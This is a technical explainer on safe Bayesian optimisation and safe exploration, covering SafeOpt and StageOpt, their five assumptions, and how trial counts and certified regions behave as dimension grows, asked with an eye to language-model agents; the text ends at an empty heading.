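# Do conservative safe-exploration guarantees scale to the action spaces of modern AI agents?

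## What does a safe-exploration guarantee promise, and what must be true for it to hold?

Safe exploration means trying new actions to learn about them while keeping every trial, or nearly every trial, within a safety limit. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering study it mainly for applications where a bad trial does damage, such as flying robots, chemical reactors and electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords. Their algorithms come with proofs that, under stated assumptions and with high probability, no trial breaks the limit. These proofs were written for problems with a few adjustable numbers. AI agents built on language models have vastly more possible actions because they act by writing text and calling software tools. Whether such proofs can apply to these agents depends first on the proofs' assumptions.

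Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned two gains in the flight controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. One gain sets how hard the drone tilts to correct an error in position, and the other damps its speed. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre. The search range for each gain was −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive gains that are certain to cause a crash. The team started with both gains at −0.4, a setting that flew badly but stayed in the air. The algorithm then ran 30 trials, found much better gains, and never tried a setting below the safety threshold. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, had already warned that ordinary automatic tuning methods that test one setting after another on the real machine may cause safety-critical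 failures.

### Safe at every trial, or only at the end

Constrained optimisation is not enough for safe exploration, because only its final answer has to satisfy the limit. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods that build a statistical model of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate and use it to choose the next measurement. The constrained version explicitly allows violations during the search, while the safe version requires every sample to satisfy the limit. Other methods allow a fixed number of failures.

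Which version is right depends on how much harm a violation would do. If a crash only wastes an experimental run, a few crashes can be acceptable in exchange for bolder exploration, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends against the strict algorithms in that situation. If a crash would destroy the robot or hurt a patient, the strict version is the relevant one. In a second tuning task on the same drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues compared the search with and without its safety constraint. Without the constraint, the search spread over a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting.

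### Modelling a function nobody has written down

Let x be an action, here a pair of gains, and let f be the safety function, which is unknown. An action is safe when f(x) ≥ h, where h is the limit. For a robot moving near an obstacle, f(x) could be the smallest distance to the obstacle during the trial. In the simplest setting, the same function measures both performance and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues used separate functions because a controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot a hard limit.

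Nothing follows about an untried action unless similar actions have similar effects. A Gaussian process turns that idea into a statistical model. It treats the values of f at any finite set of actions as random variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. For the drone the team chose a Matérn kernel, which apart from a scale factor is

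k(x, x′) = (1 + √3·r) · exp(−√3·r), where r is the distance from x to x′ divided by a length-scale.

They set the length-scale to 0.05. Settings 0.05 apart then have a correlation of 0.48, and settings 0.1 apart only 0.14, so a trial gives little information about gains 0.1 or more away.

After t noisy measurements, the model gives a prediction μₜ(x) and an uncertainty σₜ(x) at every action, tried or untried:

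μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ is the list of measurements, kₜ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tried action, Kₜ is the table of kernel values between each pair of tried actions, s² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements. With the Matérn kernel above and one noise-free measurement of 1, the prediction one length-scale away is 0.48, and the uncertainty there has fallen only from 1 to 0.88.

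Multiplying the uncertainty by a number β, the confidence multiplier, gives a lower bound ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x). A safety proof needs the true function to lie between these bounds at every action and after every trial, all at once. That is a much stronger demand than the usual error bar at a single point. The most common choice of β that meets it, which Fiedler and colleagues take from a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan, is

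βₜ = B + R·√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the noise and δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. The information gain γ is the most that a given number of measurements can reveal about f. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, and raising B by one raises the multiplier β by one.

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points, possibly infinitely many. If f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is

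‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

A function's norm measures how irregular it is relative to the kernel. Suppose two neighbouring actions have a kernel value of 0.9, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself. The least irregular function that equals 1 at both actions has a norm of about 1.03, while the least irregular one that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of about 4.47. Both functions are equally far from zero at the two actions, but the second has a larger norm because it has to change from 1 to −1 between them.

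The Lipschitz constant L is a cruder and more readable measure of regularity. It is the largest rate at which f can change per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The two measures are related. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate Lipschitz constant with B times a distance computed from the kernel, √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)). That distance is 0.447 for the two actions above, so B must be at least 4.47 for their values to differ by 2, the same figure as before.

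### SafeOpt, step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined these pieces into SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later work builds on. SafeOpt works on a finite list of actions, so the user must first turn a continuous range of gains into a grid. It starts from a safe seed S₀, which is one or more actions that the user knows to be safe before learning begins.

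In each round SafeOpt computes confidence intervals from the Gaussian process and intersects them with all earlier intervals, so that the bounds can only tighten. From the lower bounds it computes the certified set Sₜ, the actions that it can currently prove safe. An action x′ enters the set if some action x that is already in it satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The point x′ passes the check if the lowest value f could have at x, minus the most f could fall between x and x′, is still above the limit.

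Suppose, for example, that x is a single number from 0 upwards, the limit is 0.4, the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the safe seed at x = 0 has a lower bound of 1.0. The seed's margin above the limit is then 0.6. Since f can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, every x within 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 of the seed is safe. At x = 0.31 the guaranteed value is only 0.38, so the certificate fails, although the true value of f may still meet the limit. The certified set's conservativeness is the extent to which it leaves out safe actions.

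Next, SafeOpt looks for two kinds of certified action worth trying. Expanders are actions whose measurement could enlarge the certified set. Suppose the interval at x = 0.3 is 0.4 to 1.2. If the true value were 1.2, the rule would certify everything up to 0.3 + (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, so x = 0.3 is an expander. Maximisers are actions that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set. If that highest lower bound is 1.0, at the seed, an action with an upper bound of 1.2 is a maximiser, but one with an upper bound of 0.9 is not.

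SafeOpt tries the expander or maximiser with the widest interval. If the interval at the seed runs from 1.0 to 1.1, and no other candidate is more uncertain than x = 0.3, SafeOpt next tries x = 0.3, at the edge of the certified set. It then updates the Gaussian process with the result and repeats the cycle. Because of noise, SafeOpt may have to try the same action several times before the certified set grows.

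The set's growth rate depends heavily on L. Suppose the true function is f(x) = 1 − x, which puts the real boundary at 0.6, and each trial reveals f exactly. A trial at 0.3 returns 0.7 and certifies everything up to 0.45. A trial at 0.45 returns 0.55 and extends the set to 0.525. Each step halves the remaining distance to the boundary because the assumed L is twice the true slope. With the correct value of 1, the seed alone would have certified everything up to 0.6. If L had been set too low, at 0.5, the seed would have certified everything up to 1.2, and half of those actions break the limit.

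### What the theorem says

Noise prevents any algorithm from learning f exactly, so Sui and colleagues measure success against the reachable safe set, which contains the actions an algorithm could certify if it knew f to within an error ε. To construct this set, they start from the seed and repeatedly apply the certified-set rule, with f(x) − ε in place of the lower bound, until it adds no new actions. In the example with f(x) = 1 − x and ε = 0.1, the set ends at about x = 0.5, even though actions up to 0.6 are safe.

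Their theorem then has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- every trial is safe: f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1;
- after a finite number of trials, the action with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best action in the reachable safe set.

The probability covers the entire run, so with δ = 0.01 the chance of any violation is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. This is much stricter than a 1% chance of failure per trial, which would make a violation more likely than not within 70 trials if failures were independent. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, the randomness is in the measurements. The function itself is fixed, and the guarantee has to hold even for the worst function that fits the assumptions.

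The second part of the guarantee says only that SafeOpt finds the best action that a chain of certificates can reach from the seed. The best safe action overall may lie elsewhere. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes one such case, a safe region separate from the one that contains the seed. If f in the example dropped below 0.4 at x = 0.6 and climbed to 3 at x = 1.5, SafeOpt would never find that higher value. The number of trials is finite but can be large, since it grows with the size of the reachable safe set and with the information gain.

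SafeOpt mostly stayed safe in the 2015 tests. One test used film recommendations and treated a user rating below a threshold as harm. SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5, and its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from GP-UCB, a standard algorithm without a safety rule, was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user rated below the threshold. Over the whole data set, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

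The 30 drone trials without a safety violation show that the method can work on a real machine with a guessed value of the multiplier β, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead of computing it, because the theoretical value may be too conservative for experiments. They described a constant β as roughly a bound on failures per trial, not over the whole run, and guessed values do fail in simulation. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified any action whose own lower bound was above the safety limit. They proved that this simpler rule keeps the theorem's safety guarantee when β is valid, but it makes full exploration of the reachable set hard to prove.

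### Five assumptions

The proof for SafeOpt, and for most of its descendants, rests on five conditions.

1. A safe seed. Someone knows at least one safe action before learning starts, and every action in the seed really is safe.
2. Known regularity. The user has a kernel that suits f, a numerical upper bound B on its RKHS norm and, for the original rule, a Lipschitz constant L.
3. A measurable safety signal. Every trial returns a number, f(x) plus noise, and the noise averages to zero and has a known scale.
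4. A stationary environment. The function f stays the same from the first trial to the last.
5. Repeatable trials. Each trial starts from the same conditions and leaves nothing behind, so the algorithm can run the same action again and average out the noise.

Assumption 1 is often easy to meet in robotics, because a simulation or an engineer's experience usually supplies a setting that performs badly but does no harm. The assumption is also necessary, because without it a model with a typical prior, which predicts zero everywhere, has too little information to certify any action as safe.

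Assumption 2 causes the most trouble. On a finite list of actions, with a rich enough kernel, every function has a finite RKHS norm, so an upper bound always exists, but the algorithm needs its numerical value. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterisations of the norm and found no way to turn realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound in any non-trivial case. The bound therefore has to be guessed. If the guess is far too high, the intervals widen until exploration stops, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Fiedler and colleagues tested a low guess by running SafeOpt 10,000 times in simulation on a function with a norm of 10, with the bound set to 2.5 and δ set to 0.01. Violations occurred in 1,338 runs, where the theorem would have allowed about 100.

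Their remedy, an algorithm called LoSBO, removes B from the safety rule. It certifies x′ when y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where y is the reading from a trial at x and E is the largest possible noise. A reading of 1.1 with noise of at most 0.1 gives the lower bound of 1.0 from the worked example, and therefore the same certified distance of 0.3. If L and E are correct, safety is certain rather than probable. An engineer can at least reason about what L should be, since it is a rate of change, but someone still has to supply it.

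Work since then has tried to replace the guess with sampling. Tokmak and colleagues generate random functions that agree with the measurements so far and use them to estimate an upper value for the norm. Their proof needs a new assumption, that the norm of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) drop both B and L and assume that f itself is drawn from a distribution that the user can sample. With that model they tuned a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm, without any violations. Engineers may find it easier to describe plausible functions than to name a norm. But the user now has to justify a whole distribution, and the guarantee no longer covers the worst function that fits the assumptions.

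The kernel can also be wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed its length-scales before the first flight and did not adjust them as data came in, because intervals from a refitted kernel are not guaranteed to contain the true function. Stenger and colleagues cite safety violations that Wischnewski and colleagues reported in 2019 when such settings were wrong.

Assumption 3 rules out trials that return only pass or fail. If an unstable controller forces the operator to stop the experiment, the only result is "failed", and the Gaussian process has no measure of how badly it failed to fit. The standard intervals hold for noise with thin tails and the same spread at every action. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) aims to remove this restriction. The Furuta pendulum method also allows heavy tails and a spread that varies with the action, if the user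 can draw samples from the noise distribution.

Wear is a common threat to assumption 4. As actuators age, old measurements no longer describe the system accurately, and a certificate based on them may no longer hold. To address this, Stenger and colleagues describe either building the expected drift into the kernel or deleting old data. Changes that the user can observe in advance are easier to handle. Berkenkamp and colleagues treated the drone's flying speed as an extra input to the model, which required at least one certified action at every speed they encountered.

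Assumption 5 is the easiest to overlook. Sui and colleagues considered only problems in which "decisions do not cause state transitions", because this allowed simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. The drone meets this condition because it can fly back to its starting point after each trial, and the team treated small errors in the starting position as noise. An action that bent a rotor would violate the assumption, because the next trial would use a drone that behaves differently.

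### Three things that go by the name of dimension

The question of whether such guarantees scale is usually about dimension. That can mean the number of tunable parameters (the dimension of x), the number of values that describe the system's state at a given moment, or the number of distinct actions on the list. These three quantities can differ enormously within a single problem.

| Problem | Parameters or features | Size of the state | Distinct actions |
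|---|---|---|---|
| Drone gains, Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2 | 12 | one per grid point |
| Simulated functions, Sui and colleagues | 2 | none | 2,500 |
| Spinal stimulation in rats, Sui and colleagues | 4 | not modelled | 126 |
| Film recommendation, Sui and colleagues | 20 | none | 1,682 |

The drone's state consists of three positions, three velocities, three angles and three angular velocities. None of these twelve variables appears in the safety model, because the controller handles them during the flight and the algorithm works only with two gains and the resulting score. Stenger and colleagues regard this as a main reason the approach needs so few trials, because a controller of known structure turns a dynamic problem into a static one, typically with fewer than ten parameters. A neural network that controls the same drone directly can have thousands or millions of parameters.

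The number of actions depends on the number of parameters only when the actions come from a grid. At 50 grid points per parameter, two parameters give the 2,500 actions of the simulated test, and ten would give almost 10¹⁷. The film problem has no grid. It models a user's rating as a linear function of 20 features, so there are 20 coefficients to learn whether the catalogue holds 1,682 films or a million.

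## How many trials does certification need as dimension grows?

The number of trials in SafeOpt's theorem depends on how much there is to learn about the safety function, and that grows with d, the number of adjustable parameters.

### Measuring how much there is to learn

Suppose an algorithm measures f at a list A of actions. For a Gaussian process with noise variance s², the measurements reveal this much information about f:

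info(A) = ½ · ln det(I + K_A / s²)

Here K_A is the table of kernel values for the actions on the list, and det is the determinant. The information gain γₜ is the largest value of info(A) over all lists of t actions. It depends on the kernel, the noise and the space of actions, but not on f.

With a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance and a noise variance of 0.01, one measurement gives ½ ln(101) = 2.31 nats of information. Measuring the same action again raises the total only to 2.65, while measuring a second, uncorrelated action raises it to 4.62. Information gain is therefore high when the space contains many actions whose values are nearly uncorrelated, and each added parameter multiplies the number of such actions.

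### The StageOpt bound

In 2018 Sui and colleagues published StageOpt, which first expands the certified set by SafeOpt's rule and only then searches the set for the best action. This separation allows a bound on the cost of certification alone. The bound covers n safety functions at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, StageOpt certifies everything reachable to within an error ε after at most t trials, where t is the smallest whole number that satisfies

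t / (βₜ² · γₙₜ) ≥ C · (M + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²)

- βₜ is the confidence multiplier, which itself grows roughly with the square root of the information gain.
- γₙₜ is the information gain for n·t measurements, because each trial returns one measurement per safety function.
- M is the number of actions that an algorithm could reach from the safe seed if it knew the safety functions exactly.
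- ε is also the interval width at which StageOpt stops measuring.

The proof turns shrinking uncertainty into a count of trials. For one safety function it runs as follows.

1. The confidence interval at the action tried has a width w of at most 2βσ, where σ is the model's uncertainty there before the trial.
2. A trial at an uncertain action reveals a lot of information, and the total information cannot exceed γ. It follows that the squared widths w², added up over all trials, come to at most Cβ²γ.
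3. StageOpt always measures the expander with the widest interval. As long as the certified set stays the same, no new expanders appear and no interval widens, so the latest width is the smallest so far. After m such trials, w² is at most the average, Cβ²γ/m.
4. Once w falls below ε, either the certified set grows or nothing within reach remains uncertified.
5. Each growth adds at least one action, so the set can grow at most M times. Multiplying the trials per growth by M + 1 gives the bound.

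With a noise level s of 0.1, an ε of 0.1, a multiplier of 2 and an information gain of 50, steps 1 to 4 allow about 35,000 trials before each growth. With 2,500 reachable actions, the total bound is about 87 million trials.

The bound is a worst case, so real runs can finish much sooner, and a huge bound does not prove that a particular problem is hard. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns on a 32-channel electrode for a patient with tetraplegia. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern in 564 trials over ten weeks, and the physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations.

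### How information gain grows with dimension

This literature mostly uses two types of kernel. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance in length-scales, describes extremely smooth functions. Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter ν, and a lower ν allows rougher functions. As ν goes to infinity, the suitably rescaled Matérn kernel becomes the squared-exponential one. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 for their drone.

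For the squared-exponential kernel, γₜ grows at most like (ln t)^(d+1), a bound from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). For the Matérn kernel, the best current rate is t^(d/(2ν+d)). In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) proved that this rate is exact up to a constant factor.

| d | Grid with ten points per axis | γₜ, squared-exponential | γₜ, Matérn ν = 3/2 | γₜ, Matérn ν = 5/2 |
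|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (ln t)² | t^0.25 | t^0.17 |
| 2 | 100 | (ln t)³ | t^0.40 | t^0.29 |
| 5 | 100,000 | (ln t)⁶ | t^0.63 | t^0.50 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | (ln t)¹¹ | t^0.77 | t^0.67 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | (ln t)²¹ | t^0.87 | t^0.80 |

These rates omit constant factors, which also depend on d. An exponent close to 1 means that most of the space is still unknown even after many trials, so a well-chosen new trial provides almost as much information as the early ones did.

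### When the bound stops giving a number

For the Matérn kernel, the StageOpt bound gives a finite number of trials only in low dimension. When γ is large, β² grows in proportion to γ, so β²γ grows like γ². The inequality has a solution for every ε only if t grows faster than γ², which requires an exponent below one half in the table. Solving d/(2ν+d) < ½ gives

d < 2ν

The drone's kernel meets this condition with two gains but not with three. A kernel with ν = 5/2 first fails at five parameters. When d = 2ν, the left side of the inequality levels off, so no number of trials is enough if ε is small enough.

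The condition was stricter when StageOpt appeared. The Matérn rate from 2009 had the exponent d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)), which requires d(d+1) < 2ν, so even the drone's two gains would have failed the condition. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) improved the exponent to its current value, up to logarithmic factors. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) refined the Matérn analysis and added bounds for several other kernels. The 2020 proof relied on a technical assumption about the kernels that, as far as Janz and colleagues know, nobody has verified for either kernel in the table, and their own proof doesn't need it.

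Janz and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so no better estimate of γ can move the threshold beyond d = 2ν. The other possible repair is a multiplier without γ, but they cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that rules this out in general for measurements chosen one after another.

The squared-exponential kernel passes the test in every dimension, but the number of trials required can be very large. With all omitted constants set to one, the sharpest rate for γ², also from Janz and colleagues, first drops below t at about 50,000 trials for d = 2 and about 10¹² for d = 5. These figures are only a rough guide, since the true constants could change them substantially.

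StageOpt works on a finite list of actions, where the number of trials needed is always finite. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses the fact that, for any kernel, γₜ on a list of |D| actions grows no faster than |D|·ln(t|D|). Substituting this into the StageOpt bound gives a number of trials proportional to |D|²·M, ignoring logarithmic factors. On the five-parameter grid, with most of the actions reachable, that is around 10¹⁵ trials.

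A stronger assumption about f helps more. Amani and colleagues treat the safety function as a random draw from the Gaussian process rather than an arbitrary function with a bounded norm. The squared multiplier is then 2·ln(|D|t²π²/(3δ)), which contains no γ. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 trials, the multiplier is 7.0 for a list of 100 actions and only 11.5 for a list of 10²⁰. β²γ therefore grows more slowly than t for every Matérn kernel in every dimension. But the user has to justify a whole distribution for f, as with the Furuta pendulum method.

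### Taking the number of actions out of the bound

The factor M + 1 in the StageOpt bound grows as fast as the grid does, but the proof does not need it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, work directly in a continuous space, where counting actions makes no sense. Their rule is to measure any certified point whose interval is at least ε wide, and to stop when none is left. Each trial then contributes at least ε² to a sum of squared widths that cannot exceed Cβ²γ. The number of trials t therefore satisfies

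t / (βₜ² · γₜ) ≤ C / ε²

With the numbers used earlier, this allows about 35,000 trials for the whole run, because the proof keeps a single count instead of starting a new one each time the certified set grows, as the StageOpt proof does. The same argument would work for StageOpt, which also measures only where the interval is at least ε wide while it expands the set. The factor M + 1 therefore came from restarting the count in the proof, and safety does not require it.

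Robots also benefit from being free to measure any sufficiently uncertain point, because they have to travel to each point they measure and cannot always go to the most uncertain one. The 2024 framework assumes the robot's dynamics are known and only the safety constraint is unknown.

The dimension limit remains. Prajapat and colleagues assume that β²γ grows more slowly than t and call this "not restrictive" for common kernels whose eigenvalues decay fast enough. For a Matérn kernel, fast enough means d < 2ν. This condition becomes demanding in their follow-up, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), where the unknown function describes the system's motion and takes both the state and the controls as inputs. A drone with twelve state variables and four control inputs would have d = 16 and need a kernel with ν above 8, far smoother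 than those in the table.

### A bound for finite state spaces

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a simpler estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their proof needs a known Lipschitz constant L but no norm bound. The agent moves between a finite number of states, the effect of each move is known, and the safety of each state is not. Exploration ends after at most

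t ≤ D · |S| · N

moves. |S| is the number of states, and D is the greatest number of moves that the shortest path between two certified states can take. N is the number of nearby measurements that brings the error bound at a state below a chosen target. The target has to exceed L times the averaging radius, because averaging over neighbours leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

One of their tests used a 20 × 20 grid with L = 0.08, an averaging radius of 1, noise of 0.04 and δ = 0.05. For a target of 0.1, their formula gives N = 97. If every state is safe, D is 38 and the bound is about 1.5 million moves. For a five-dimensional grid with ten points per axis, N rises only to 143 and D to 45, but the bound rises to about 640 million moves. Nearly all of the increase comes from the number of states, which grows from 400 to 100,000.

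Murali and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, since each measurement also informs neighbouring states. Their method saves computing time because an update takes the same time however much data the agent has, while the time for a Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a Gaussian process method. They acknowledge that their method needs more measurements, and they leave higher dimensions to future work.

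### Is safety or exploration to blame?

All of these are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might in principle need far fewer trials. Lower bounds limit how much better it could be. In 2017 Scarlett and colleagues proved one for ordinary noisy optimisation, with no safety limit at all. For a Matérn kernel, finding an action within ε of the best takes a number of trials that grows like

(1/ε)^(2 + d/ν)

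The number of trials can grow exponentially with dimension because a good action can lie in a narrow bump. Suppose f is flat except for one bump of height about ε. If the norm of f is at most B, the bump must be at least about (ε/B)^(1/ν) wide. It could then be in any of about (B/ε)^(d/ν) separate places, and checking each place takes about s²/ε² noisy measurements. With ν = 3/2 and ε a tenth of B, there are about 22 places for d = 2, about 2,200 for d = 5 and 4.6 million for d = 10, up to constant factors.

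The number of trials needed for exploration therefore grows exponentially with d, even without a safety rule. An algorithm can avoid this growth only by assuming more about f, for example that it is a sum of functions of a few parameters each, or by pursuing a weaker goal, such as finding the best nearby action.

In 2025, Prajapat and colleagues used the 2017 result to derive a lower bound for learning a system's dynamics. Their safe algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel. The gap is larger for the Matérn kernel, and the lower bound does not show whether safety accounts for any of it.

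Experiments also suggest that many trials go to exploring more than the task requires. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) built GoOSE, an algorithm that checks an action's safety only when an ordinary optimiser proposes it. Its worst-case bound still depends on the size of the reachable safe set, but in simulated two-dimensional worlds it needed 2.5 times fewer samples to find a safe path than a method that explores the whole safe set. Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE as an optimiser only in one and two dimensions, where the safe set has much less irrelevant boundary to skip than in ten.

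### When safety costs almost nothing

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, compared the cost of exploration with and without a safety limit. In reward-free reinforcement learning, an agent explores first and receives its goal later, so it has to learn enough to pursue any goal. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the best known method without a safety limit needs about HS²A/ε² episodes, where ε is the tolerated loss of reward. With a safety limit during exploration, their algorithm needs about

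(HS²A / Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

The number of trials depends on S, A and H in the same way with or without the safety limit. The limit only multiplies the number of trials by a factor that does not depend on the number of states, S. If the states form a d-dimensional grid with ten points per axis, S is 10^d in either case.

The result has several conditions:

- The agent knows a baseline policy whose average cost is below the limit τ by a known margin κ.
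- The limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, not to each action or even to each episode as it turns out.
- The number of states and actions is finite. In a second version of the result, a small number of hidden features describes how states change. Its cost grows with the fourth power of the number of features and the square of the number of actions.
- Some policy has an average cost clearly below the limit. Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy achieves.

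The "nearly no additional" claim treats Δ and κ as constants, but a strict limit makes Δ small. Huang and colleagues scale each episode's total cost to lie between 0 and 1, so Δ cannot exceed the limit τ. A limit of 0.1 therefore multiplies the bound on trials by at least 100, and a limit of 0.01 by at least 10,000. If the safety limit after exploration differs from the one during it, the bound contains another such factor.

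The limit on averages also makes exploration much easier. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the baseline has an average cost of 0.05. In about 5% of episodes, chosen at random, the agent could then follow a policy certain to cause the maximum cost and still meet the limit. It doesn't have to build a chain of certificates from the safe seed to a distant region, as SafeOpt does because its limit applies to every trial.

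### Lower bounds that include safety

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) gives a lower bound on the number of trials a learner needs to find the best of d coordinates, each with its own range of safe values. The bound has the usual term for showing that a coordinate is not the best, and a second term, absent from problems without safety constraints, for locating that coordinate's safety threshold. It holds even for a learner that may try any safe value from the start. The terms add up over coordinates, so when the coordinates are similar, the extra trials in the bound grow in proportion to d, not exponentially.

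For rewards and constraints that are linear in the action's features, *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) proves a lower bound on the number of measurements needed. The bound scales similarly to the number its algorithm uses but does not match it exactly. It counts only the measurements needed to confirm the right answer, and leaves out those needed because a growing certified set requires establishing safety in a particular order. The paper conjectures that a different proof technique would give a better bound.

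Both results rely on simple structure, with separate coordinates in one case and linear functions in the other. Neither gives a lower bound on the extra trials needed to expand a certified set step by step for a general smooth function in d dimensions.

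## Why does the certified region stay small in many dimensions?

Higher dimension also makes certificates more conservative, which is a separate problem from the number of trials. A user who can run a million trials must still choose each one from the certified set. If the existing data certify little beyond the safe seed, that set contains few useful points for the extra trials to test.

### How much space a safe point certifies

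Under SafeOpt's rule, an action with lower bound ℓ certifies every action within a distance of (ℓ − h)/L. In two dimensions these actions form a disc, and in d dimensions a ball. With a margin of 0.5 above the limit and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius r is 0.5. For even d, the volume of the ball is

π^(d/2) · r^d / (d/2)!

If the safe action is at the centre of a cube with sides of length 1, the ball just touches each face. But the ball's share of the cube's volume shrinks rapidly as d grows, because the corners get farther from the centre.

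| d | Share of the cube inside the ball | Distance from centre to corner | Share of a safe ball certified at five-sixths of its radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.71 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.58 | 16% |
| 20 | about 2.5 parts in 100 million | 2.24 | 2.6% |

The second column exaggerates how conservative the certificate is if most of the cube is unsafe. The last column therefore assumes that the safe region is itself a ball and that the certificate reaches five-sixths of the way to its edge in every direction. That is good coverage along any single line, but in 20 dimensions it leaves out 97% of the safe actions, because the fraction covered is multiplied by five-sixths for each dimension.

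The Lipschitz constant can also grow with d. If each parameter on its own can lower f by 1 per unit of distance, changing ten of them together can lower it by √10 per unit. The same margin then certifies a radius of 0.16, and the ball's share of the ten-dimensional cube falls from 0.25% to about 2.5 parts in 100 million.

The certified region's volume matters most when good actions could be anywhere in the action space. If a good action lies close to the seed, the algorithm only needs a safe route to it.

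SafeOpt's grid also limits how far the certified region can grow, though this limit is avoidable. With a budget of 10,000 grid points, two parameters get 100 points each, about 0.01 apart, while eight parameters get about three points each, 0.5 apart. If the certified radius is less than 0.5, no neighbouring grid point falls inside it, and the set cannot grow. In their 2025 work on estimating the RKHS norm, Tokmak and colleagues saw this effect when they tuned six and eight numbers that shift the output of a trained controller in two simulated walking robots. SafeOpt barely explored, even with a low norm bound that should have let it explore more widely. Their own algorithm uses a separate, finer grid in small cubes around each tried action, and it improved both robots without a safety violation.

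### How the multiplier shrinks the ball

The lower bound ℓ = μ − βσ falls as the confidence multiplier β rises, and in the standard theorem β rises with the information gain. With a norm bound B of 1, a noise size R of 1 and δ = 0.01, β is 5.6 at an information gain of 5, 11.5 at a gain of 50 and 32.8 at a gain of 500. Information gain rises faster in higher dimensions, so the bounds also widen faster.

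To see the effect on the certified set, suppose repeated trials have shown that f is almost exactly 1 at some action, and the limit is 0.4. With a squared-exponential kernel of unit variance, the uncertainty σ near that action roughly equals the distance from it in length-scales. The simpler rule, which certifies an action from its own lower bound, then certifies actions up to about 0.6/β length-scales away. That distance is 0.11 length-scales for an information gain of 5, and 0.05 for a gain of 50.

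Halving the radius leaves about a quarter of the certified area in two dimensions, but less than a thousandth of the certified volume in ten. A wider bound therefore shrinks the certified region much more in high dimensions, even without the faster growth of the information gain.

### A constant in place of the theorem

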